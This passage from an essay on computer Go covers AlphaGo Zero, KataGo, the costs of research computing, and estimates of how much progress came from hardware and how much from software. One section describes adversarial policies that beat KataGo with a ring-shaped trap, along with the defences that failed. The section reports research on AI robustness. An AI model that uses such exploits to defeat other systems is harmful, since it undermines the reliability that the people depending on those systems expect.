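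AlphaGo Zero also dropped the playouts, the random games that had started the advance in 2006, but kept the tree search. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, running on 4 TPUs against its opponent's 48. A larger version, trained for 40 days, reached a rating of 5185. Its network alone, playing its most probable move without any search, was rated 3055, close to the distributed AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. The tree search added more than 2,100 points.

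Other programs soon caught up with the AlphaGo of 2015. computer-go.info lists even games in July 2017 in which Zen and the Taiwanese program CGI each beat the 9-dan professional Chou Chun-Hsun 2–0. DeepMind never released AlphaGo, and the strongest program that anyone can download is now KataGo, which also learns from self-play and combines one network with a tree search. Volunteers help train it on their own computers. KataGo's training site announced a "very strong large model" in April 2026.

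### Losing to players that amateurs can beat

Ratings like these measure how a program does against opponents who are trying to play good Go. Tony Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query that copy's network to predict its replies. The trained program won 97% of its games against a KataGo that ran 4,096 simulations per move, where 64 are enough for superhuman play. Amateurs beat the attacking program easily.

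The attacker makes a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a closed loop of stones, and then surrounds the loop from outside. KataGo treats the loop as safe until it is too late to save it. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to do this by hand and beat several top programs without a computer's help. Some wins came against KataGo running 10 million simulations per move. As with the older programs, more search did not reliably correct the misjudgment of a group. Gailly had likewise beaten HandTalk by learning its weaknesses.

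The same trick works on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and others, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this worked. The new KataGo networks never lost to the original attacker, but a retrained attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network, even at 65,536 simulations per move.

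They tried two further defences. First, they trained a KataGo network and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute, then won 81% of its games at 512 simulations per move. They also replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, which does not build its representation of the board from small squares, but this program lost to the ring attack as well. They suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges.

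There is little sign that anyone has solved the problem since. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) repeats the 97% figure without testing a newer network, and the latest published win rates appear to be against the network of May 2024. It is unknown whether the large network of April 2026 resists a newly trained attacker.

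## What the discoveries cost in research computing

Rémi Coulom tested Crazy Stone on a desktop PC, while DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero on millions of games of self-play. Match records seldom include the computing used for testing and training, but readers can estimate it roughly from the tables in the programmers' papers.

### One PC and a four-processor computer

Coulom wrote his paper on tree search alone, and his Athlon 3400+ PC ran about 17,000 random 9×9 games a second. To tune the rule for passing results up the tree, he searched 1,500 positions with 524,288 playouts each. That is 786 million playouts, or about 13 hours on the PC, and he repeated the process a few times. The five 100-game matches he reports add about three and a half days of computing.

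He left other parts untested. In the playouts, he gave rescuing a stone a priority of 1,000 and capturing one a priority of 10,000, and did not try other values. He studied Crazy Stone's tactical mistakes to find the small allowance that keeps weak moves in the search.

An intern, a doctoral student and two researchers developed MoGo. Gelly's thesis, *Une contribution à l'apprentissage par renforcement ; application au Computer-Go* (2007), devotes one of its three main chapters to Go, alongside work on Bayesian networks and continuous control problems. Wang and Gelly had access to one computer with four processors, and their tables contain about 7,300 test games.

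Those games took a modest amount of computing. In 2007 MoGo ran 4,300 playouts a second, so a search of 70,000 playouts took 16 seconds, and a 9×9 game in which MoGo made 30 moves took about eight minutes. The 3,200 games at this setting would have taken 18 days on one processor. All 7,300 games, including some 1,500 slower ones on 13×13, would have taken about 80 days on one processor, or three weeks on all four. The true total was higher, since papers seldom list failed experiments.

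Learning patterns from expert games took even less computing. Coulom needed about an hour of processor time. One of his features required 63 random games from each of 131,939 positions, or 8.3 million games, which would have taken about 37 minutes of that hour. A rival method published the same year took 8.75 days and learned from only a subset of the moves. The matches that measured how much the patterns improved play took far more computing than the learning. Crazy Stone's thinking time in them adds up to about 13 hours on the small board and 30 days on the full board.

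### How many games a small gain takes

If a program wins about half its games, the standard error of its win rate after n games is 0.5/√n. That is 5 percentage points after 100 games, 1.6 after 1,000 and 0.5 after 10,000.

Suppose a new version would win 52% of its games against the old one in the long run, a gain of about 14 Elo points. After 1,000 games, the two-percentage-point lead over 50% is only 1.3 standard errors, a difference that chance often produces. After 2,500 games it is two standard errors, but about half of all such tests would still fall short of that threshold by chance. Detecting the gain four times out of five takes about 4,900 games. Playing both versions against a third program, such as GNU Go, takes about four times as many games in total, because both results contain sampling error. Halving the gain also quadruples the number of games.

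Large improvements take few games to confirm. MoGo's playout rules raised its win rate against GNU Go from 41.2% to 80%, and a hundred games with each version would have been enough to show the improvement. The effects of fine tuning were harder to measure. Wang and Gelly tried several fixed scores for untried moves and won 45% of 600 games with a score of 1.0 and 43.4% of 500 games with 1.1. The standard error of that difference is about 3 points, so there were too few games to tell which setting was better.

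They also multiplied MoGo's exploration bonus by various factors. Factors between 0.8 and 1.2 gave win rates between 36% and 42%, with standard errors of about 3 points. Only extreme factors were clearly bad, such as 0.05, which cut the win rate to 3%. Reusing a move's value from two moves earlier seemed to them to help on large boards, but they said they had run too few experiments to claim it.

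Testing many changes also produces false gains. If a programmer tests 20 worthless changes with 1,000 games each and keeps the best, that change will appear to raise the win rate by about three percentage points.

### Why fast games and CGOS mattered

Gelly and Silver played 2,300 games for each setting of RAVE's constant k, which reduced the standard error to about one percentage point. This was feasible because they used the small board and only 3,000 playouts per move. MoGo needed about 0.7 seconds per move and 21 seconds per game, so each setting took about 13 hours of its thinking time. At the 128 minutes per game that Coulom gave Crazy Stone on the full board, 2,300 games would take one processor 204 days.

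CGOS further reduced the computing a programmer had to supply, because each entrant runs on its owner's computer and a programmer runs only one side of each game. Gelly and Silver describe its games as lasting 5 minutes on 9×9 and 20 minutes on 19×19. If each side has that much time and uses all of it, a program can play up to 144 games a day on the small board, or about 1,000 a week, but only 36 a day on the full board. Playing a variety of opponents also avoids the exaggerated results of self-play.

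Tests on the 9×9 board could understate or overstate a technique's value on 19×19. Gelly's thesis reports that RAVE improved MoGo most in "higher dimensions", presumably larger boards, so 9×9 tests may have understated its value. Erica's balanced playout weights gained nine percentage points against Fuego on 9×9 but nothing on 19×19.

### Training costs, 2014 to 2019

Once Go programs used neural networks, most of the compute reported in published research went into training. DeepMind's first AlphaGo paper gives training times of three weeks on 50 GPUs for the policy network, a day for improving it by self-play and a week for the value network. These times don't include playing the 30 million games that supplied the value network's positions. At 3 milliseconds per move and 250 moves per game, those games would have taken 260 GPU-days.

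AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, at about 0.4 seconds per move. The AlphaGo Zero paper does not state how many machines this took. If a game lasts 200 moves and each machine had four TPUs, the number AlphaGo Zero used in matches, DeepMind used about 1,500 machines, or 6,000 TPUs. AlphaZero (2018), a more general version that also learned chess and shogi, trained on Go for 13 days, with 5,000 TPUs generating its games.

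| Program | Processors used in training | Time | Processor-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Storkey's network, 2014 | 1 GPU | 4 days | 4 |
| Darkforest, 2015 | 4 GPUs | about 2 weeks | about 56 |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | 50 GPUs | about 29 days | about 1,450 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | about 6,000 TPUs (estimate) | 3 days | about 18,000 |
| AlphaZero, 2018 | 5,000 TPUs | 13 days | 65,000 |
| ELF OpenGo, 2019 | 2,000 GPUs | about 2 weeks | about 28,000 |
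| KataGo, 2019 | fewer than 30 GPUs | 19 days | under 570 |

A processor-day in 2019 bought much more arithmetic than one in 2014, so the table understates the rise up to AlphaZero.

KataGo reversed the trend. David Wu, who wrote it while working at the trading firm Jane Street, reported in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) that it surpassed ELF OpenGo's final network with about a fiftieth of the computing. It saved computing partly by searching most self-play moves quickly and only some thoroughly. Its network also learned to predict who would own each point at the end, which gave it up to 361 results per game to learn from, while AlphaZero's network had only the winner. Wu noted that much of the saving came from methods that were not specific to Go, and that techniques designed for Go added more.

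Reaching a new level of strength for the first time took far more computing in 2017 than in 2006, when a few processor-months were enough. But the computing needed to match a level already reached fell by a factor of fifty in little more than a year. Wu, however, knew from AlphaZero that the approach would work, which DeepMind did not know when it started. The table covers only the successful final runs. AlphaGo's value network failed on the first attempt, and nobody has published how much computing such failures used.

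Developing the idea behind AlphaGo Zero did not take thousands of TPUs either. Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber, at University College London, independently developed much the same training loop, in which a network learns from the results of its own tree search. They tested it on the game Hex, on a 9×9 board, and published it in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), some months before DeepMind's paper. Showing that the loop could produce a program stronger than any human at full-size Go took far more computing.

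### Thought, cheap tests and "The Bitter Lesson"

The programs of 2006 and 2007 are good evidence that important insights can come from thought and tests that need little computing. Kocsis and Szepesvári derived UCT from the mathematics of slot machines, Coulom's algorithm learned useful patterns in an hour, and four processors were enough to find MoGo's playout rules.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning and a supervisor of David Silver's doctorate, drew a different lesson from the same history. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that general methods that use more computing win in the long run because computing keeps getting cheaper. In his account, building in human knowledge helps at first, but progress later levels off, and the breakthrough comes from large-scale search and learning. He used Go as one of his main examples, writing that the enormous early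 efforts to avoid search by using knowledge of the game proved irrelevant, or worse, once programmers applied search effectively at scale.

The sequence from HandTalk to AlphaGo Zero fits Sutton's account well. The hand-written programs leveled off, and AlphaGo Zero discarded the human games and the playouts too. The years between fit less well. From 2007 to 2014, tree search needed hand-written or learned Go knowledge to beat GNU Go on the full board at practical speeds, and Zen, whose playouts contained a lot of such knowledge, was among the strongest programs. Sutton can answer that this is the short-term help he described, but his account is hard to test because he gives no date by which knowledge should stop helping.

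Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, replied within days in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He objected, among other things, that people had built knowledge into the successful networks by designing their structure, such as the convolutional layers that treat every part of an image alike. Go programs use the same layers for the same reason. KataGo supports his point more strongly, since some of its gains came from knowledge of Go, which reduced the computing it needed.

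Sutton's argument also does not explain why more computing is needed. An idea may work only on a large scale, or researchers may need many experiments to find it. In the first case, someone could discover the idea on a small computer and then have to wait for faster ones, as Abramson did when he found random sampling too slow to be practical. In the second, nobody finds the idea until researchers can run enough experiments. Both problems contributed to the delay between Gobble and Crazy Stone, as did the missing insight.

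### Would experiments hold back automated research?

The difference matters for predicting what happens if AI systems take over much of AI research. They could produce ideas much faster than people do, but would still have to test those ideas on a limited number of processors.

*How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong, offered prizes of up to $10,000 for an experiment in which old and new chess engines would play each other on both old and new hardware. The experiment was meant to separate better software from software that had merely adapted to bigger machines, and so help show how much progress a huge increase in research effort would produce. The post asked entrants to leave out, where possible, any knowledge that an engine's developers had generated on large computers, such as tables of solved endgames, because including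 it could greatly overstate what human research had achieved.

One commenter objected that this approach would not work for neural networks, citing Go. KataGo held a 5 dan rank on the Online Go Server while running on a single processor core and evaluating one position per move. He wrote that old engines could not reach that rank even on large clusters. He attributed the improvement mainly to hardware that had made large networks practical, since tree search and the other algorithms were old. The author replied that he was not sure neural-network research differed so much from other software research, and that returns to effort in several other fields would still be some evidence.

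The KataGo example only partly supports the commenter. KataGo needs so little computing to play because its developers had already used a great deal of it in training. Under the author's rule for endgame tables, most of that strength would not count as a gain from human research. But Wu's fiftyfold reduction in training computation came from better methods, and it allowed the strong network to be trained on far fewer GPUs.

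*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines the same question for language models. It estimates the computing used to develop 36 innovations that went into training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them could have been developed within strict limits, such as eight Nvidia H100 processors or the total computing that OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Among the innovations that used substantial resources, the requirement doubled each year. Computer Go shows a similar mixture of ideas that needed little computing and ideas that needed increasing amounts.

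Economists ask whether extra research labour can make up for a shortage of computing. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two economic models to data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In the first, labour could replace computing fairly easily. The second accounted for the fact that experiments near the size of the best AI models need more computing as those models grow. In that version, labour and computing were complements, so extra researchers without extra computing would soon add little.

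The two results differ on whether a small experiment can replace a large one. Go programmers routinely used 9×9 boards and fast games in place of larger experiments, with mixed success. Tree search, RAVE and learned patterns worked on both board sizes, but Erica's balanced weights did not carry over, and Pachi's best settings changed with the number of playouts. Coulom's doubts about searching the full board with a single tree proved wrong within two years.

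Better judgement can also save computing, up to a point. One programmer estimated that nine out of ten reasonable-looking additions made a Go program weaker. At that rate, if each addition takes 4,900 games to test, finding one two-point improvement takes about 49,000 games. A researcher, human or automated, whose ideas worked half the time would need about 9,800. Even a researcher who was always right would need 4,900 games to confirm each gain, unless people accepted the change untested.

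## Published estimates of the hardware and software shares

Katja Grace estimated in 2013 that faster hardware accounted for "around half" of the progress in computer Go. Thompson, Ge and Manso reported in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) that computing power explained 49% of it. The two figures are close, but they measure different things. Neither method can separate the effect of a better program from that of the faster hardware it needed.

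### Grace's estimate

Grace wrote her survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and it also covers chess, factoring large numbers and several other problems. For Go she collected the Ing prize matches, Zen's ranks on KGS, and the ratings of programs that entered KGS tournaments from 2005 onward. For earlier years she used guesses by Fotland and from Sensei's Library, a Go wiki. The Ing matches showed a gain of slightly less than one stone a year, and Zen gained close to one dan a year. She concluded that programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades.

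She estimated how much of this progress faster hardware should have produced and credited software with the rest. Her estimate for hardware came from the scaling curves of Dailey and of Baudiš and Gailly, in which doubling the computing power adds roughly 100 Elo points, with smaller gains from later doublings. She does not show how she got from these curves to "around half", but the calculation is easy to reconstruct. If processors doubled in speed every two years, hardware added about 50 Elo points a year. If a stone is worth 100 points, progress of one stone a year equals 100 points a year, and hardware supplied half of that.

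The value of a stone is the weak link, because measurements of it differ by a factor of three.

| Elo points per stone | Where the value comes from | Hardware's share of one stone a year |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | Pachi against Fuego | 71% |
| 100 | round figure | 50% |
| 150 | Many Faces against its previous version | 33% |
| 230 | Coulom's figure for KGS around 5 dan | 22% |

Pachi's ranks on KGS need no conversion. They suggest that doubling computing power is worth about a quarter of a stone against people, so a doubling every two years would add about an eighth of a stone a year. This probably underestimates the gain from faster processors, because Pachi got most of its extra power from additional computers, which help less.

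Grace also applied curves from tree-search programs to decades in which the best programs were hand-written. According to computer-go.info, extra processor power did little for Go programs between about 2000 and 2006. In the extreme case where speed added nothing before 2006 and half a stone a year from then until 2013, hardware would have supplied 3½ of the thirty stones, or 12%. Faster computers probably helped the programs of the 1980s, so the true figure should be higher.

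Grace called her data noisy and warned that such estimates may be optimistic, because people notice and measure the problems on which progress is fast. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) repeats that warning when it cites her. *Trends in algorithmic progress*, published by AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, restates "with low confidence" her result for all the areas together, that better algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware. AI Impacts has not updated the figures since 2013.

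### One stone a year and the jump of 2006

Grace described progress in most of her areas as incremental and fairly smooth "on the scale of years". She called the Ing record jumpy, unlike most of the others, but did not treat 2006 as a break in the trend.

One reason is that she measured strength on the full 19×19 board. MoGo gained 550 Elo points on the 9×9 board in the four months after July 2006, but on 19×19 tree search at first only matched the older programs. A graph of the best program's strength each year jumps only if a new method starts far ahead of the old one, and gets steeper if the new method starts behind and overtakes it.

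Progress in computer Go did speed up. By Wedd's rules, the best programs gained about six grades between 1991 and 1997, or one a year. They gained fewer than five between then and August 2008, or less than half a grade a year, and more than five in the next four years, or about 1.4 a year. The average for the whole period is about three-quarters of a grade a year, close to Grace's figure, but the fastest of these three rates was about three times the slowest. If programs made no progress between 1997 and 2006, they gained nearly five grades in the two years to August 2008.

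Grace's graphs would not have made this easy to see, because the only one that covers both the decade before 2006 and the years after it plots guesses by Fotland and Sensei's Library. Grace was right that progress on the full board looks steady over decades, but that is poor evidence that the ideas behind it were small, because a single new method can end a slow period and bring the average rate back up.

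### The data behind the 2022 estimate

Neil Thompson and Shuning Ge of MIT and Gabriel Manso of the University of Brasília studied chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. For Go they relied mainly on Wedd's list of games between people and programs. They had 104 observations from 1990 onward that gave both a program's strength and its hardware.

In his undergraduate thesis, *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2021), Araujo, who is the Manso of the later paper, explains how the data were prepared. He started from the rank of the human opponent, subtracted one grade for each handicap stone, and counted a professional grade as a quarter of a stone. He then converted the result to the European Go Federation's scale, on which amateur grades are 100 points apart and a professional 9 dan has 2940. For stronger programs he used the ratings that their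 developers had published, such as 5185 for AlphaGo Zero. The top of his scale therefore depends largely on games between versions of one program, which tend to exaggerate differences in strength.

His formula also has no term for who won the game. For the 1998 games, it would rate Many Faces at 24 kyu after its 29-stone loss to Müller in August and at 4 kyu after its nine-stone losses to the trainees in November. Unless the data leave out such losses, they contain errors of this size that are unrelated to computers.

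Araujo measured computing power in floating-point operations per second. For ordinary processors, he multiplied the number of cores by the clock frequency and by the number of 32-bit operations the processor can do per cycle. This peak speed is a suitable measure for neural networks, but playouts consist mostly of looking up points on the board and branching on what is there. A processor that does eight times as many multiplications per cycle may run playouts hardly any faster. The measure ignores time limits, so a program gets the same figure in a blitz game as in a game that lasts all day. It also leaves out the computing used to develop a program, such as the thousands of TPUs that generated AlphaGo Zero's training games before it played on four.

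Thompson and colleagues fitted a straight line relating programs' Elo ratings to the logarithm of computing power. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 246 Elo points, with a standard error of 24. They found that computing power had doubled every year and that programs had gained 84 Elo points a year.

Two of the paper's numbers cannot be right. It gives the growth in computing power after 1990 as about a hundred billion-fold, but doubling every year gives a factor of about a billion in 30 years, or 270 million in the 28 years that Araujo's data cover. The paper's later figure of 390 million fits much better.

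The other mistake is in the F statistic, which compares what the fitted line accounts for with what it leaves unexplained. With one explanatory variable and n observations,

F = R² / (1 − R²) × (n − 2),

where R² is the share of the variation in the ratings that the line accounts for. With an R² of 0.49 and 104 observations, F is about 98. The paper prints 218 for Go, which is also its figure for chess, where it fits. Araujo has 94.6 for Go, so somebody probably copied the chess value into the wrong column. Neither mistake affects the slope.

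### Why R² is not a share of progress

The claim that computing power explains 49% of the improvement comes from R², which measures how closely the programs lie to the line, not what caused their ratings to rise. Two hypothetical cases show how much R² can differ from computing power's actual share of the improvement.

Suppose, hypothetically, that computing power doubles every year but programs cannot use it, and that strength rises by exactly 80 Elo points a year because programmers keep having good ideas. A graph of strength against the logarithm of computing power would still be a perfect straight line, with R² equal to 1 and a slope of 266 points per tenfold increase. Computing power would statistically account for all of the progress, even though the programmers' ideas caused it.

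In the second case, extra computing power causes all of the progress, at 246 points per tenfold increase. But each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of about 395 points, the typical distance of the real observations from the fitted line. R² would then be about 0.49, the value Thompson and colleagues found. An error of four grades is plausible for ratings that come from single handicap games.

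R² also depends on how the variables are expressed. Thompson and colleagues got 0.63 when they used the logarithm of the Elo rating, and 0.24 when they compared changes in rating between observations with changes in computing power. Reading R² as the share of progress due to computing power would give 24%, 49% or 63% from nearly the same observations.

Economists divide growth among its causes with growth accounting, which multiplies the effect of an input by the growth of that input and compares the product with total growth. Thompson and colleagues set out this calculation in their theory section, but Araujo's thesis equates the result with R². In the published numbers, a tenfold increase in computing power adds 246 Elo points. A yearly doubling is 0.3 of a tenfold step, so computing power contributes 246 × 0.3, or about 74 of the 84 points gained each year. This is 88%, nearly twice the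 share that the paper reports.

The 88% mixes two periods, because the average of 84 points a year starts in the 1970s and the computing data start in 1990. Programs improved faster in the later period. Goliath's 11 or 12 kyu in 1991 is about 950 on the European scale, and the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 was rated 3739, a gain of about 110 points a year. The 74 points would be two-thirds of that.

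### What the slope absorbs

Even two-thirds is probably too large a share for hardware, because algorithms improved as the machines got bigger. The programs of the 1990s ran on single PCs, the tree-search programs of 2008 ran on clusters, and AlphaGo combined new neural networks with hundreds of processors. Fitting a line through these points counts the effects of everything else that changed as effects of computing power.

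Sometimes a new algorithm led programmers to use more hardware. Thompson and colleagues estimated the cost of the hardware used by Go programs and found a peak in 2008, which they attribute mainly to Monte Carlo tree search. MoGo's programmers used a supercomputer because they finally had a program that could benefit from one. Thompson and colleagues concede in their conclusion that computing power's contribution includes "implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it".

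They defend a causal reading by arguing that experiments in these fields have shown that more computing improves results, and that nobody would spend so much on machines otherwise. Both arguments are good evidence that computing power helps, but they do not establish that it adds 246 points per tenfold increase. One can estimate the size of the effect by holding the program fixed. Pachi's KGS ranks imply about 27 points per doubling on the European scale, with a possible range of 13 to 40, while the fitted line gives 74. On this evidence, a yearly doubling would account for roughly a third of the 84 points.

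Comparing successive observations partly addresses the concern about shared trends. It gives a slope of 208.5, or 63 points per doubling, not much lower than the original. But successive observations often involve different programs, and a well-funded team is likely to have both better software and more processors, which could inflate the slope. Random errors in the hardware data have the opposite effect. Because hardware is on the horizontal axis, they flatten the fitted line, though nobody knows by how much here.

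Grace and Thompson's group also mean different things by hardware. Grace meant the steady improvement of processors, which doubled in speed about every two years. Thompson and colleagues counted all the computing power that programs used, which doubled every year because programmers also bought or borrowed more machines. If half of that growth came from better processors and half from larger budgets, each would account for 44% of the progress by the fitted slope, and the share for better processors would be close to Grace's half. That agreement is partly luck, because graphics processors and TPUs lowered the price of arithmetic faster than ordinary processors did.

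### Why the answer depends on the order

Some gains need both a new program and a faster machine, so even perfect data would not settle how to divide them between hardware and software. The table gives an invented example, with strength measured in stones above the old program on the old machine.

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 0 | 1 |
| New program | 2 | 8 |

Hardware accounts for one of the eight stones (12.5%) if one changes the machine first, and six (75%) if one changes the program first.

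One solution is to average over the possible orders. Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician and economist, proposed this in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings when its members can win more together than separately. Here hardware's Shapley value is (1 + 6)/2, or 3½ stones, and software's is (7 + 2)/2, or 4½. The shares always add up to the total and don't depend on which change is counted first. The method splits the five stones that need both changes equally between hardware and software. This is a rule for sharing credit and adds no information about what happened.

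There is enough data for a rough version of this table for the 9×9 board. It uses the MoGo of 2008, Dailey's tests of it against GNU Go, and a computer 90 times slower than those of 2006, about the speed of one from 1993. GNU Go represents the hand-written programs. It needed about 22 seconds per game in 2006, so the slower computer could have played a game in about half an hour. The table assumes that GNU Go would have played equally well on it.

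| Elo rating | Computer of about 1993 | Computer of 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| GNU Go | 1800 | 1800 |
| MoGo of 2008 | 1620 | 2320 |

| Order of the changes | Credit to the computer | Credit to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Computer first | 0 | 520 |
| Program first | 700 | −180 |
| Shapley average | 350 | 170 |

Hardware accounts for either none of the gain or 135% of it, depending on the order in which the hardware and software improvements are counted. The Shapley average of the two is two-thirds. Grace's method, at 100 points per doubling, would attribute 650 points of a 520-point gain to hardware and leave software with a negative share, because it applies a tree-search program's gain per doubling to every doubling.

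The Shapley average's split between hardware and software depends on how the period is divided. The faster computers arrived before the new program. Dividing the gain year by year would have credited hardware with nothing while the old program stayed in the lead, and then credited the new program with all 520 points when it took over. Applying the average to the whole period at once would have given hardware most of the credit.

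The four ratings are more useful than any division of the improvement into hardware and software shares. They indicate, for example, that the old program would play no better on the new computer, and that the new program would have played somewhat worse than GNU Go in 1993. The figures are approximate, and GNU Go was not the strongest program of 1993.

### Crossed tests and newer estimates

Grace suggested in 2013 that somebody should run old algorithms on modern hardware, as researchers in other fields have done. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) describes a study in which old programs for linear optimization ran on new machines and new programs ran on old ones. Hardware had become about 20 times faster. Algorithms had improved by a factor of about 9 for ordinary linear problems and about 50 for problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers.

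A split makes more sense in that case because the measure is speed, and a faster machine speeds up the old solver about as much as the new one. The two factors therefore multiply, and comparing their logarithms gives hardware a share of 58% for the ordinary problems and 43% for the harder ones, whichever factor is counted first. In Go the measure is strength, and a faster machine helps some programs far more than others.

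*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* also cites a 2022 study of chess that found hardware about twice as important as software. Thompson and colleagues cite a test that fills in one cell of the table for chess, new software on old hardware. A writer called Hippke found that a modern chess program on a 1994 PC would have played at Kasparov's level, years before Deep Blue did so with far more computing power.

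The paper on computer vision applies the Shapley average to about a hundred programs that recognize images. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reports that roughly 45% of the improvement came from more computing, 45% from better algorithms and 10% from more data. It also found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling the computing every nine months, with a margin of error from 4 to 25 months.

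Epoch AI points to a further problem with a different method, which measures how much less computing a newer program needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If the level is low, early programs can reach it with a little more computing, and algorithms seem to have contributed little. If it is high, early programs might need practically unlimited computing, and nearly all the progress is attributed to algorithms. Estimates of the pace of algorithmic progress can therefore differ about tenfold.

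In Go, too, the hardware and software shares depend on the level of play chosen. More computing power was enough to reach 3 dan on KGS, since Pachi went from 1 dan to 3 dan by running the same program on more processors. But Coulom expected that even a Crazy Stone a million times faster would fail to beat top professionals, so nearly all the credit for reaching that level would go to the neural networks that came later.

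Thompson and colleagues seem to have published the most recent estimate of the hardware and software shares for Go. They cite an unpublished 2022 manuscript by Manso and Thompson on what the game can teach about algorithms and the end of Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Thompson and colleagues' data end in 2018, before KataGo reduced the computation needed for training. Their measure would not include that reduction anyway, because it counts only the computing a program uses while it plays.
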